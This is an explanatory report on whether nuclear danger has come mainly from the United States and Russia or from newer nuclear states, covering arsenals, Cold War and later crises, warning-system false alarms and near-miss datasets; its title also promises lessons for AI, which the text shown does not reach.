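# Superpowers or newer nuclear states: where the danger of nuclear catastrophe has lain, and what that suggests about AI

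## How can nuclear danger be divided between superpowers and newer nuclear states?

Nuclear weapons get their explosive force from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and one can destroy a city. The United States built the first in 1945 and dropped two on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. No state has used one in war since. The danger that a state will do so again has come from two sources. The United States and the Soviet Union spent four decades preparing to destroy each other, and Russia, which inherited the Soviet arsenal, has continued the rivalry. Other states have built their own bombs, or tried to, and several of them have ongoing disputes with their neighbours.

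Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967. The other members promised never to build a bomb, and the five promised in return to move towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. In this report, the proliferators are these four and states such as Libya and Iran that sought the bomb without getting it. The superpowers are the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia.

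Britain, France and China fall in neither group, and China is the hardest to classify. It is adding warheads faster than any other country, but if it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will still have only about a quarter of either superpower's usable stockpile, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a release from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

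### The nine arsenals

In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimated the size of every nuclear arsenal in January 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile includes these and the stored warheads that armed forces could still use. The total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

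| State | First test | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia (Soviet Union) | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
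| Israel | None acknowledged; first weapons about 1967 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| All nine | | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The two superpowers hold 86 per cent of all warheads and 83 per cent of the usable ones. The four proliferators that have the bomb hold about 510 together, a little over 4 per cent of the total. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally for the Federation of American Scientists, lists roughly 70,300 warheads worldwide at the Cold War peak in 1986. Most of the fall since then came in the 1990s. The total is still shrinking, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, and the number of usable warheads has begun to rise.

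The figures for the small arsenals are much less certain than those for the large ones. The American estimate rests on numbers that the government released until recently. Israel publishes nothing and does not admit to having the bomb. It has made enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, but Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has 90, based on the number of aircraft and missiles it has to carry them and on American intelligence estimates. North Korea may have material for at least 90 warheads and has perhaps assembled 60. An error of 30 warheads would be half of North Korea's estimated arsenal but would hardly change the superpowers' share of the total.

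Information about the large arsenals is getting worse too. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, which ended the data declarations the two sides made under it. In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks and on preventing proliferation, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

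### Deterrence, alert and warning

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation so destructive that no attacker could want it. The threat works only if the victim can still retaliate after being hit, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Both superpowers secured it by spreading their weapons over land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, so neither could count on destroying all three of the other's forces at once, even in a surprise attack. According to Scouras in *Framing the Questions*, Cold War strategists concluded that neither side had much temptation to strike first, and neither had to fear a strike that would disarm it. A state with a few dozen warheads in a handful of places has a harder time reaching the same assurance.

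Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on ballistic missiles are on high alert, meaning that their owners can launch them at short notice. Nearly all are American or Russian, and the rest are British and French. Pakistan stores its warheads separately from its missiles, as India does with nearly all of its warheads and China with most. India and China may have begun to deploy a few, though the evidence is thin.

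A state with a launch-on-warning policy fires its missiles once its sensors report an incoming attack, before the enemy's warheads land. This keeps land-based missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but it leaves a leader only minutes to find out whether the attack is real. The United States and Russia therefore look for confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar. China appears to be building a similar system. The US Department of Defense reports that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

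High alert therefore involves a trade-off. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes how weapons ready to fire are thought to deter an attack more strongly but are also easier to fire by mistake. The right level of alert depends on whether war is more likely to start from a deliberate attack or a mistaken launch, and nobody has measured either probability.

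### How a nuclear war could start

Baum and colleagues sorted the ways a nuclear war could start into 14 scenarios, most of which are either deliberate or inadvertent. In a deliberate war, a state knowingly strikes first, typically because a crisis or conventional war has gone badly. In an inadvertent war, a state mistakenly thinks it is already under nuclear attack and launches what it believes is retaliation. The mistake can come from a computer fault, human error, a military exercise that looks like an attack, or something with no military purpose.

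Two other kinds of event can set off a war without being one. An accidental detonation is an explosion that nobody ordered, such as a bomb going off in a fire or an aircraft crash. An unauthorised detonation is one that somebody did intend, against the wishes of the state's leaders. Baum and colleagues count neither as nuclear war unless it leads one state to attack another, which it might if a government mistook an explosion on its own soil for the enemy's opening blow. (In everyday speech "accidental nuclear war" often means the inadvertent kind, which muddles the two.)

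In their account, a government at any moment has some inclination to use its nuclear weapons and some threshold that the inclination must cross before it acts. Nobody can observe either exactly, so the probability of war at that moment is the probability that the inclination exceeds the threshold. A war or a severe crisis raises the inclination on both sides, but a false alarm can raise it on only one side while the other is unaware that anything is wrong.

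These routes to catastrophe are not equally open to every state. A false alarm from a warning satellite is most dangerous in a country that has such satellites and keeps missiles ready to launch in response. For most of the nuclear age, those countries have been the superpowers. Any nuclear state that is losing a conventional war could escalate deliberately. The chance of an accident grows with the number of weapons that crews move and handle, which raises the risk for the superpowers, but it also depends on how safe the designs and procedures are.

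### Probability, severity and the choice of threshold

In its simplest form, risk is probability times severity, so a war's expected deaths per year are its annual probability times the number of people it would kill. Small annual probabilities also accumulate. If the chance of war is a constant p each year, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An annual chance of 1 per cent becomes about 10 per cent over a decade and 63 per cent over a century.

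Scouras accepts that risk depends on both likelihood and harm, but objects to multiplying them. He argues that a remote chance of an immense war and a fair chance of a single terrorist bomb might give the same product, though they call for different policies. One alternative is to pick a level of harm and ask how likely each war is to exceed it. The result then depends heavily on the level chosen, as a set of invented numbers shows.

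| Invented case | Annual probability | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proliferator fires one weapon | 1% | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Two proliferators fight a nuclear war | 0.4% | 20 million | 80,000 |
| The superpowers fight a nuclear war | 0.1% | 2 billion | 2 million |

If the threshold is one detonation, the proliferator with a single weapon is the greatest danger. A 2024 survey of nuclear experts used 10 million deaths as its threshold for a nuclear catastrophe. At that level, the single weapon no longer qualifies, and a war between proliferators is four times as likely as a war between superpowers. At a billion deaths, only a war between superpowers qualifies. The superpowers also account for the most expected deaths, by a factor of 25.

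One disputed figure, the number of people killed by smoke from burning cities, can reverse this comparison. Some scientists expect the smoke to block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting, an effect known as nuclear winter. If the smoke from the war between proliferators killed 2 billion people instead of 20 million, that war's expected deaths would rise to 8 million a year, four times the superpowers' figure.

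President Obama, calling for a world without nuclear weapons, said that the threat of global nuclear war had gone down while the risk of a nuclear attack had gone up. Both claims can be true because they use different thresholds, the largest possible war for the first and any detonation at all for the second.

### Who should a war be charged to?

Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities and the death tolls, it would still be unclear how much of the danger to attribute to the superpowers, because some of the wars people worry about are between a superpower and a newer nuclear state. For example, one could attribute the danger of a nuclear war between the United States and North Korea to the United States, which has some 3,700 usable warheads against North Korea's 60. One could also attribute it to North Korea, since without its bomb the two countries would have far less reason to fear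 a nuclear exchange. Or one could attribute it to the two together, on the grounds that neither produces the danger alone.

There are at least three rules for doing the accounts:

- **By pair.** Each war belongs to the two hostile states or blocs that would fight it. Wars between a superpower and a proliferator get a column of their own.
- **By who starts the war.** The whole of the danger goes to the side that begins it.
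- **By whose weapons do most of the killing.** The danger follows the warheads that actually land.

Every rule assigns a war between Russia and NATO, the American-led alliance, mainly to the superpowers. An India–Pakistan war that stayed between those two countries clearly belongs to the newer nuclear states. The rules differ on wars between a superpower and a newer nuclear state, so a claim that "most" nuclear danger comes from one group may depend on which group its author has put those wars in without saying so.

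Counting nuclear danger by pairs of states avoids disputes over blame but leaves part of the danger undivided. Counting by which state starts the war can give an ambiguous answer. If American aircraft bombed North Korean missile sites with conventional weapons and North Korea replied with a nuclear strike, the United States would have started the war, but North Korea would have started the nuclear war. Inadvertent war is even harder to classify this way, because the state that fires first believes it is firing second. Counting by which state kills more people usually points to the superpower, because its arsenal is much larger, but it would point to North Korea if the United States answered a nuclear strike with conventional forces alone.

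None of the rules deals well with danger that passes from one group to the other. Scouras counts any detonation anywhere as nuclear use because it could draw in the major nuclear states, so superpower weapons might cause most of the deaths in a war that two proliferators began. Superpowers can also add to the danger from newer nuclear states. Wilfred Wan, who directs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction, argues in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) that hostility among the leading powers is weakening the treaties that restrain the spread of nuclear weapons. He notes that some governments have responded to the war in Ukraine by reconsidering whether to acquire their own nuclear weapons.

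### The two positions

Those who place most of the danger with the superpowers point first to the size of the arsenals and how quickly they could be used. Only the United States and Russia have thousands of usable warheads, and they own nearly all the warheads on high alert. The Cold War also looks less safe in hindsight than it did to the people running it. Records released since then reveal false alarms, accidents and misunderstandings that Scouras judges were arguably more likely to have led to nuclear use than any calculated attack. In this view, relief after the Soviet collapse led governments to discount the one war that could wreck both countries and much of the world. The rivalry has since revived, and no treaty now limits either arsenal.

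Those who see the danger in newer nuclear states start with the chance that anyone will use a nuclear weapon at all. Each new nuclear state brings new quarrels and another stock of weapons that could be stolen or set off by mistake. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan have long debated whether deterrence keeps such states as careful as the superpowers learned to be. President George W. Bush thought deterrence could not be relied on against "rogue" states and terrorists, and used this to justify striking them first. North Korea has since built its arsenal, and an Iranian bomb might prompt neighbouring states to build their own. India and Pakistan have continued to fight since acquiring nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that, according to SIPRI, probably have nuclear roles.

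## How close did the superpowers' crises come to nuclear war?

Neither superpower has ever fired a nuclear weapon at the other, but that does not show how close they came. Writing about 1962 in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Sergey Radchenko argues that there is no objective measure of "the brink" and that nobody can put a number on something that did not happen. Historians can still establish what the leaders decided in each crisis, and what lower-ranking officers might have done on their own.

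The first direct armed confrontation came in Berlin in 1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been pressing the Western powers to leave their half of the city since 1958, and East Germany, which was losing its population through Berlin, urged him to act. East Germany built the Wall in August. In October American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a crossing point until both governments agreed to pull them back. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a Chatham House study of cases of near nuclear use, leaves Berlin out, mainly because the evidence suggests that the two sides understood each other and escalated as a deliberate hedge. In the Cuban crisis a year later, each side badly misread the other.

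### October 1962: the leaders' decisions

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, within range of most American cities. Fidel Castro's government wanted protection after defeating an American-backed landing by Cuban exiles the year before, but the plan was Khrushchev's. Radchenko thinks doubts about the reliability of Soviet missiles were probably part of Khrushchev's motive. Cloud over the island hid the deployment until mid-October, when an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites.

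President Kennedy's advisers were split between an air strike, probably followed by an invasion, and a naval blockade. Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on 22 October, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war. American bombers went to their highest state of readiness short of war. Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back before they reached the blockade line, which gave both leaders several more days to negotiate.

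Neither man seems to have considered striking first. On 26 October Castro wrote to Khrushchev raising the idea of a nuclear strike on the United States. Khrushchev was horrified and talked about it for days, as Radchenko recounts in Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024). The surviving notes of the Soviet leadership's meetings are patchy, but they give no sign that the leaders intended to fire the missiles in Cuba.

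The leaders found it harder to control events than their own intentions. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without asking Moscow, killing its pilot. American commanders had expected to respond to a shootdown by bombing the anti-aircraft site, but Kennedy held them back. The same day another U-2 pilot got lost and flew over Siberia, as History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger* notes. Scott Sagan found in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the American fighters sent to protect the plane carried nuclear air-to-air missiles.

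That evening the president's brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and they worked out much of the settlement. Khrushchev would remove the missiles. Kennedy would publicly promise not to invade Cuba and secretly withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev was in such a hurry that he broadcast his acceptance by radio. Soon afterwards he told an Eastern Bloc diplomat, "This time we really were on the verge of war," in a remark published by George Mason University.

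### The weapons Kennedy did not know about

The Soviet force in Cuba also had tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons, including cruise missiles and short-range rockets that could have hit an invasion fleet or a beachhead. American planners did not know they were there. Radchenko says the former defence secretary Robert McNamara turned white when he learned of them decades later at a conference of veterans and historians.

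Whether the Soviet commander, Issa Pliyev, could have fired them on his own authority is still in dispute. Radchenko told Meduza that Khrushchev withdrew that authority on 22 October, once he realised Kennedy was about to speak. In a more cautious essay for Engelsberg Ideas, Radchenko says Pliyev probably never had it. The case that he did rests on instructions dated 8 September that nobody signed or sent. From 22 October Moscow repeatedly forbade Pliyev to use any nuclear weapon without further orders. The Kremlin may have repeated the order out of care, or because it was unsure the first one had settled the matter.

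The doubt about General Pliyev's orders matters most for the invasion that Kennedy rejected. If American troops had landed, Pliyev would have been under attack, perhaps out of touch with Moscow, with nuclear weapons available whatever his orders were. If he had used them, Kennedy would have had to decide how to respond. The blockade kept both men from facing these decisions, though Kennedy could not have known how much danger it avoided.

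### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines had left the Kola Bay, near Murmansk, on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The US Navy, which did not know about the torpedoes, hunted the submarines with practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. On 27 October its ships cornered one of them, B-59, commanded by Captain Valentin Savitsky. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was also aboard.

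The popular version, in which Savitsky wanted to fire and Arkhipov's veto saved the world, goes back to Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on B-59. Orlov told his story to the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, and a translation is in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. He describes a submarine with flat batteries, air at 45 to 50 degrees Celsius and men fainting from carbon dioxide. In his account, after about four hours of explosions Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, lost his temper and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. Orlov quotes him as shouting, "We will die, but we will sink them all." Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

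Orlov mentions a consultation but no veto. Peace News, a pacifist paper that has reviewed the evidence, maintains that Savitsky needed both officers' consent to fire and that Arkhipov probably helped to change his mind.

Other officers place the most dangerous moment later, after B-59 had surfaced at night to charge its batteries. An American aircraft flew low over the submarine, firing tracer and dropping flares that blinded the men on the conning tower. Savitsky thought war had begun. He ordered an emergency dive, called for the nuclear torpedo to be prepared, and started down the ladder, but a signalman and his searchlight were blocking the way. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The National Security Archive (2022) assembled this version from several recollections, including a 2012 interview by its researcher Svetlana Savranskaya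 with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines.

Accounts disagree about how far the order got. Ketov said it never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. According to Peace News, which draws on Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, preparations had begun, Arkhipov had to stop them, and the crew then closed the torpedo doors. None of the men behind the surface version saw what happened between Savitsky and Arkhipov on the tower. Arkhipov did, but when he spoke about it at a 1997 conference in Moscow, he avoided the nuclear question and left out his own part. He said only that a captain in Savitsky's place could have dived on instinct, believing he was at war, and that within a couple of minutes it became clear that the aircraft was firing past them.

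Radchenko is sceptical of the story, which he calls contradictory oral history, and he endorses another historian's judgement that the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small". In May 2022 the Russian defence ministry declassified files on the Cuban deployment, which the Wilson Center has described. Radchenko hoped to learn more about Arkhipov from them but found nothing, though he adds that this proves little, since a report from the submarine may still exist. The draft report that the submarine commanders prepared in December 1962 also omits the incident. The archive takes this as a sign that they meant to keep it secret, but they may also have left it out because it was minor.

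Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that bad communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet captains to contemplate using tactical nuclear weapons on more than one occasion. She is nonetheless sometimes grouped with Radchenko as a doubter.

Savitsky probably ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, since several men who served with him recalled the order. Nobody has shown that the crew came close to launching it. If they had fired it, Kennedy would have faced the same decision as after a nuclear strike on a beachhead, and a general war would have been possible but not automatic. A less disputed danger is that American sailors spent days harassing submarines whose most powerful weapon they knew nothing about.

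### October 1973: a war that allies began

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and their early success raised the war's first nuclear question, which was whether Israel would use its own weapons. In 1976 *Time* magazine reported that Israel had assembled 13 nuclear bombs in the first days of the war. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to an Israeli minister, later gave the historian Avner Cohen a more modest account, in which the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, proposed preparing for a nuclear demonstration on 7 October and the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused. In a 2013 study for the American research organisation CNA, Elbridge Colby, Cohen and colleagues judged that Israel probably took some precautionary steps with its nuclear forces, but they did not find that it had come close to using them.

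The superpowers' alert came late in the war. Israel had recovered and, despite a ceasefire, was encircling an Egyptian army. On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Nixon that if the United States would not join him in enforcing the ceasefire, he might have to act alone. Nixon, deep in the Watergate scandal, did not attend the meeting that followed. As a warning, Henry Kissinger and a handful of other officials raised American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness.

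Moscow did not respond with its own alert. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who sat in on the Kremlin's discussions, recalled that the leadership was baffled by the American move and chose to ignore it. Washington meanwhile pressed Israel to stop, and Egypt dropped its request for superpower troops in favour of a United Nations force that excluded them. The crisis ended within about a day.

Lewis and colleagues' table of near-use cases lists Israel as the only state involved in October 1973. A study of the superpowers would more naturally list the American alert. Both choices are defensible, so the same war can count towards either group. Egypt and Syria started the fighting and Israel's advance brought on the final crisis, but the threat of a Soviet–American clash came from the superpowers' decision to back their clients with their own forces.

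### November 1983: was Moscow afraid of Able Archer?

The scare of November 1983 involved no client state. From 7 to 11 November NATO ran Able Archer 83, a command exercise that rehearsed the steps from conventional war to the release of nuclear weapons. Relations were already very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, a Soviet warning satellite had reported a false attack later that month, and new American missiles were due in West Germany within weeks. The chiefs of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had told their officers to look for signs that NATO was planning a surprise attack.

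A 1990 review for the White House, which the US government released in 2015, found that some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on alert during the exercise. It concluded that the United States might unknowingly have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the activity and advised against raising the Western alert in response. If he had advised raising it, Soviet officers would have seen NATO forces mobilising for real during an exercise that simulated mobilisation.

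Later historians have doubted that Moscow was close to striking. Vojtech Mastny questioned the war scare in 2009, and Simon Miles went further in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using records from the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies. Miles argues that Soviet intelligence watched these exercises every year and knew this one was a drill, and that the KGB's system for detecting an attack was still too rudimentary to trigger anything. He found no sign that the Soviet leadership expected an attack that week.

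The two views can be reconciled. Alerted aircraft are evidence that some commanders took precautions, but not that the Kremlin meant to use the aircraft. The sceptics have the better case on intentions, though their case does less to rule out the risk Perroots avoided, that two cautious militaries would each react to the other's precautions.

### Ukraine, autumn 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 revived the fear that a state would use nuclear weapons deliberately. By September Ukrainian forces had broken through in the north-east and were threatening some of Russia's best troops around the southern city of Kherson. President Putin annexed four Ukrainian provinces, none of them fully under his control, and said he was not bluffing when he threatened to use every available weapon.

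Bob Woodward reported in his book *War* (2024) that American intelligence then put the chance of Russia using a tactical nuclear weapon at 50 per cent, up from earlier estimates of 5 and 10 per cent. David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported that the CIA thought the likelihood might reach 50 per cent or more if Ukraine shattered Russia's southern lines and looked able to retake Crimea. That condition matters because, if such a collapse had a one-in-five chance, a 50 per cent risk after it would add only 10 percentage points to the overall risk. In the end, Russia withdrew from Kherson in November with its army largely intact.

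The estimate also did not cover war between Russia and NATO. Radchenko expected a nuclear strike in Ukraine to bring conventional retaliation, with many further steps, and chances to pull back, before the superpowers attacked each other's territory. A single tactical weapon would probably kill far fewer than 10 million people, so most of the catastrophic risk came from the escalation that might have followed.

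The Biden administration tried to prevent the first step by having Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, warn his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, that the United States would end the restraint it had shown in Ukraine if Russia used nuclear weapons. Radchenko thinks American threats may have deterred Russia, but he allows that Putin may only have been signalling. He thinks the episode shows how much has improved since 1962, because American intelligence spotted the possible preparations at once and officials knew whom to call. He is less sure about the leaders, because Khrushchev had lost a son in the Second World War and Kennedy had fought in it, whereas Putin has no such experience and has said he could never imagine himself in Khrushchev's place.

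The 2022 crisis over Ukraine began with a superpower's own policy, as the Cuban one had. Khrushchev chose to ship the missiles and Putin chose to invade, and no ally forced either of them to. Able Archer also came out of the rivalry between the superpowers, while Berlin had mixed origins. Of these crises, only the one in 1973 began with other states' war pulling the superpowers in. Clients still made some of the others harder to control, as Castro did with his letter. Ukraine's advance in 2022 also raised the pressure on Putin, though Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion he had ordered.

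### After New START

The 1962 settlement led to the first hotline between Washington and Moscow and, within a year, to a partial ban on nuclear tests. Limits on the arsenals followed in the 1970s. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers until it expired on 5 February 2026.

According to Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if Washington did the same, but says it got no reply. The Trump administration wants any new agreement to include China. Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that China wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts before it accepts limits.

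Just after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which, if it existed, has now run out. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, published in the autumn, the United States and Russia have no arms-control treaty, tacit understanding or negotiations for the first time since the 1970s. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding miscalculation survive, including one from 1971, but they don't limit weapons.

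The Shenzhen declaration in November did not fill the gap. The text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) devotes two sentences to nuclear weapons, after paragraphs on the United Nations, petroleum and the International Criminal Court. Xi Jinping also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a channel for crisis communication among the three powers. These would address dangers like those of 1962 and 1983 more directly than a cap on warheads would.

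New START never covered the tactical weapons at issue in Cuba and Ukraine, and both superpowers are now giving short-range weapons or nuclear threats a larger role. In 2024 Russia widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons to include a conventional attack that critically threatened the sovereignty or territory of Russia or its ally Belarus. Soha, citing an August 2026 NBC report, says the Pentagon is studying a strategy that emphasizes short-range nuclear weapons more, to give the president more options in a conflict.

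## How dangerous were the false alarms, and what do near-misses prove?

In October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev had almost two weeks to work out what the other wanted, but a leader who is warned of incoming missiles has only minutes to decide how to respond. An intercontinental missile flies between the superpowers in about half an hour, and detecting it, assessing the signal and sending orders to launch crews take up much of that time. A nuclear war could therefore start by accident even without a crisis, if nobody catches a fault in the warning system in time.

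### From sensor to decision

Warning satellites look for the heat of a rocket's exhaust. Radars on the ground pick up the missile minutes later, as it climbs over the horizon. Computers compare these signals with what a missile should look like and sound an alarm if they match. Officers then decide whether to believe the alarm.

Baum and colleagues describe three steps in the American procedure. An alarm automatically opens a missile display conference. If the officers there cannot dismiss the alarm, they pass it up to a threat assessment conference. The last step is a missile attack conference, which briefs the president and the secretary of defense and can end in an order to launch. Russia probably has a similar process. A false alarm can start a war only if people at every step fail to recognize that it is false.

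A war that began with a false alarm might skip the early stages of escalation. In a worsening crisis, a state might fire one weapon and wait for the enemy's response, but it has little reason to start small if it thinks hundreds of warheads are already in the air. Baum and colleagues allow that a mistaken launch could involve only a few weapons, but in the earlier model they build on, the first launch is the start of full-scale war.

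### Five false alarms

In 1960 a new American radar system in Greenland indicated, with 99.9 per cent certainty, that the Soviet Union had launched long-range missiles. The radar had picked up the rising moon. NORAD, the American and Canadian command that assesses such warnings, had no other sign of an attack, and Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, which made an attack seem unlikely. The officers decided that the new system was at fault.

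On 9 November 1979 a technician loaded a training tape of a Soviet attack into a NORAD computer that was handling real warnings. Missile crews went on high alert and bombers prepared to take off. Officers called a threat assessment conference, found that the radars and satellites showed no attack, and ended it after six minutes. Senator Charles Percy, who was at NORAD headquarters, recalled that panic broke out and the minutes felt like hours. Marshall Shulman, a State Department official, wrote afterwards that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

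NORAD tightened its rules on the evidence needed for a launch on warning, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip set off new alerts and bomber crews again got ready. Lewis and colleagues recount that at 2.26 a.m. on 3 June General William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 220 incoming missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that no other system had detected them. The story is well known, but its date is uncertain because Lewis and colleagues put it in 1980 in their history of the incident and in 1979 in their findings. Odom may therefore have been reacting to the 1979 tape rather than the 1980 chip failure.

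The Soviet Union's best-known false alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for its warning satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was covering a supervisor's shift, saw a report that the United States had launched five missiles. His orders were to report this to his superiors at once, because the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to respond. Petrov judged the alarm false because Soviet doctrine held that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and because the system could not find the missiles' trails. He then had to wait 15 to 20 minutes to learn whether he was right. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

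Baum and colleagues write that Petrov declined to report the matter to his superiors, while Lewis and colleagues say he reported it as a false alarm. If he did report it, his superiors also had a chance to overrule him and did not. Lewis and colleagues accept that someone higher up might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov.

The equipment worked properly in the last of the five incidents. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had sent Russia a letter the month before with the launch window and expected landing zone, but the information never reached the radar crew. On radar the rocket looked like an American submarine-launched missile. Russian officers feared that a single warhead exploding high above Russia might blind their radars ahead of a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin received the briefcase used to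 authorise a nuclear launch and spent several minutes on the telephone with his chief of staff, General Mikhail Kolesnikov, until it was clear that the rocket would land outside Russia.

The Norwegian alarm is the only one of these five known to have reached a head of state. Baum and colleagues describe Russian forces preparing to retaliate if more missiles followed, then standing down when the satellites detected none. That sequence is less alarming than their statement that Russia nearly launched.

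### When the checks fail together

A second source of information ended most of these alarms. That safeguard doesn't work if the sources fail together, and several less famous incidents in Baum and colleagues' dataset show how that can happen.

In November 1961 Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, lost contact with the Greenland radar and with NORAD at the same moment. This looked like the start of an attack, so the command ordered its alert crews to prepare for take-off. The cause was one telephone switch in Colorado. AT&T was supposed to have built separate circuits but had not. In May 1967 a solar storm interfered with the warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and England, and NORAD feared that the Soviet Union was jamming them.

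The checks failed most completely on 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban crisis. Radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. A satellite had come into view while a test tape of an attack was running. The office that should have told the operators about the satellite was busy with other crisis work, and the radars that could have checked the report were not operating. The operators discovered their mistake only when the expected time of impact passed without an explosion. American leaders could wait for proof because their submarines and airborne bombers would have survived a first strike.

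### The Goldsboro bombs

A weapon can also come close to detonating by accident, without a false alarm. On 24 January 1961 an American bomber lost a wing near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell. One broke apart when its parachute failed. The other stayed largely intact, but five of its six safety devices failed. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, later said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion.

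The armed forces had tried to decide how much of this risk to accept. Lewis and colleagues cite a 1955 army report that set the acceptable chance of a hydrogen bomb exploding by accident inside the United States at 1 in 100,000 a year. The report based this limit on the damage done by earthquakes and other natural disasters over the previous 50 years. For a smaller atomic bomb, it accepted 1 in 125. In 1957 another military office proposed keeping the chance for any one hydrogen bomb below 1 in 10 million over an assumed ten-year life. At Goldsboro, only one of six safety devices was left to prevent the bomb from exploding.

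An explosion there would have been a disaster for North Carolina but not, in itself, a nuclear war. Seven years later, an accident at Thule in Greenland came closer to combining a detonation with a false alarm, when a burning bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the American warning radar. No nuclear explosion followed, but one that destroyed the radar would have looked very much like an opening strike.

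### Two lists of near-misses

A near-miss is an event that could plausibly have led to the use of a nuclear weapon but did not. In 2014, Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House counted 13 cases in which someone considered using nuclear weapons and misjudgement nearly led to their use. They left out weapon accidents such as Goldsboro. In 2018, Baum and colleagues compiled a much broader dataset of 60 incidents for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group. It includes accidents, threats, contingency plans, terrorists' attempts to obtain a bomb, and the Second World War, in which the United States did use nuclear weapons.

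Sorting both lists by the main nuclear state in each incident gives the following totals. Some assignments are debatable, such as counting the 1969 border conflict between the Soviet Union and China as Soviet.

| Main nuclear actor | Lewis and colleagues | Baum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union or Russia | 9 | 44 |
| Britain | 1 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| India and Pakistan | 2 | 3 |
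| Israel | 1 | 2 |
| North Korea | 0 | 1 |
| South Africa | 0 | 1 |
| Non-state groups | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 13 | 60 |

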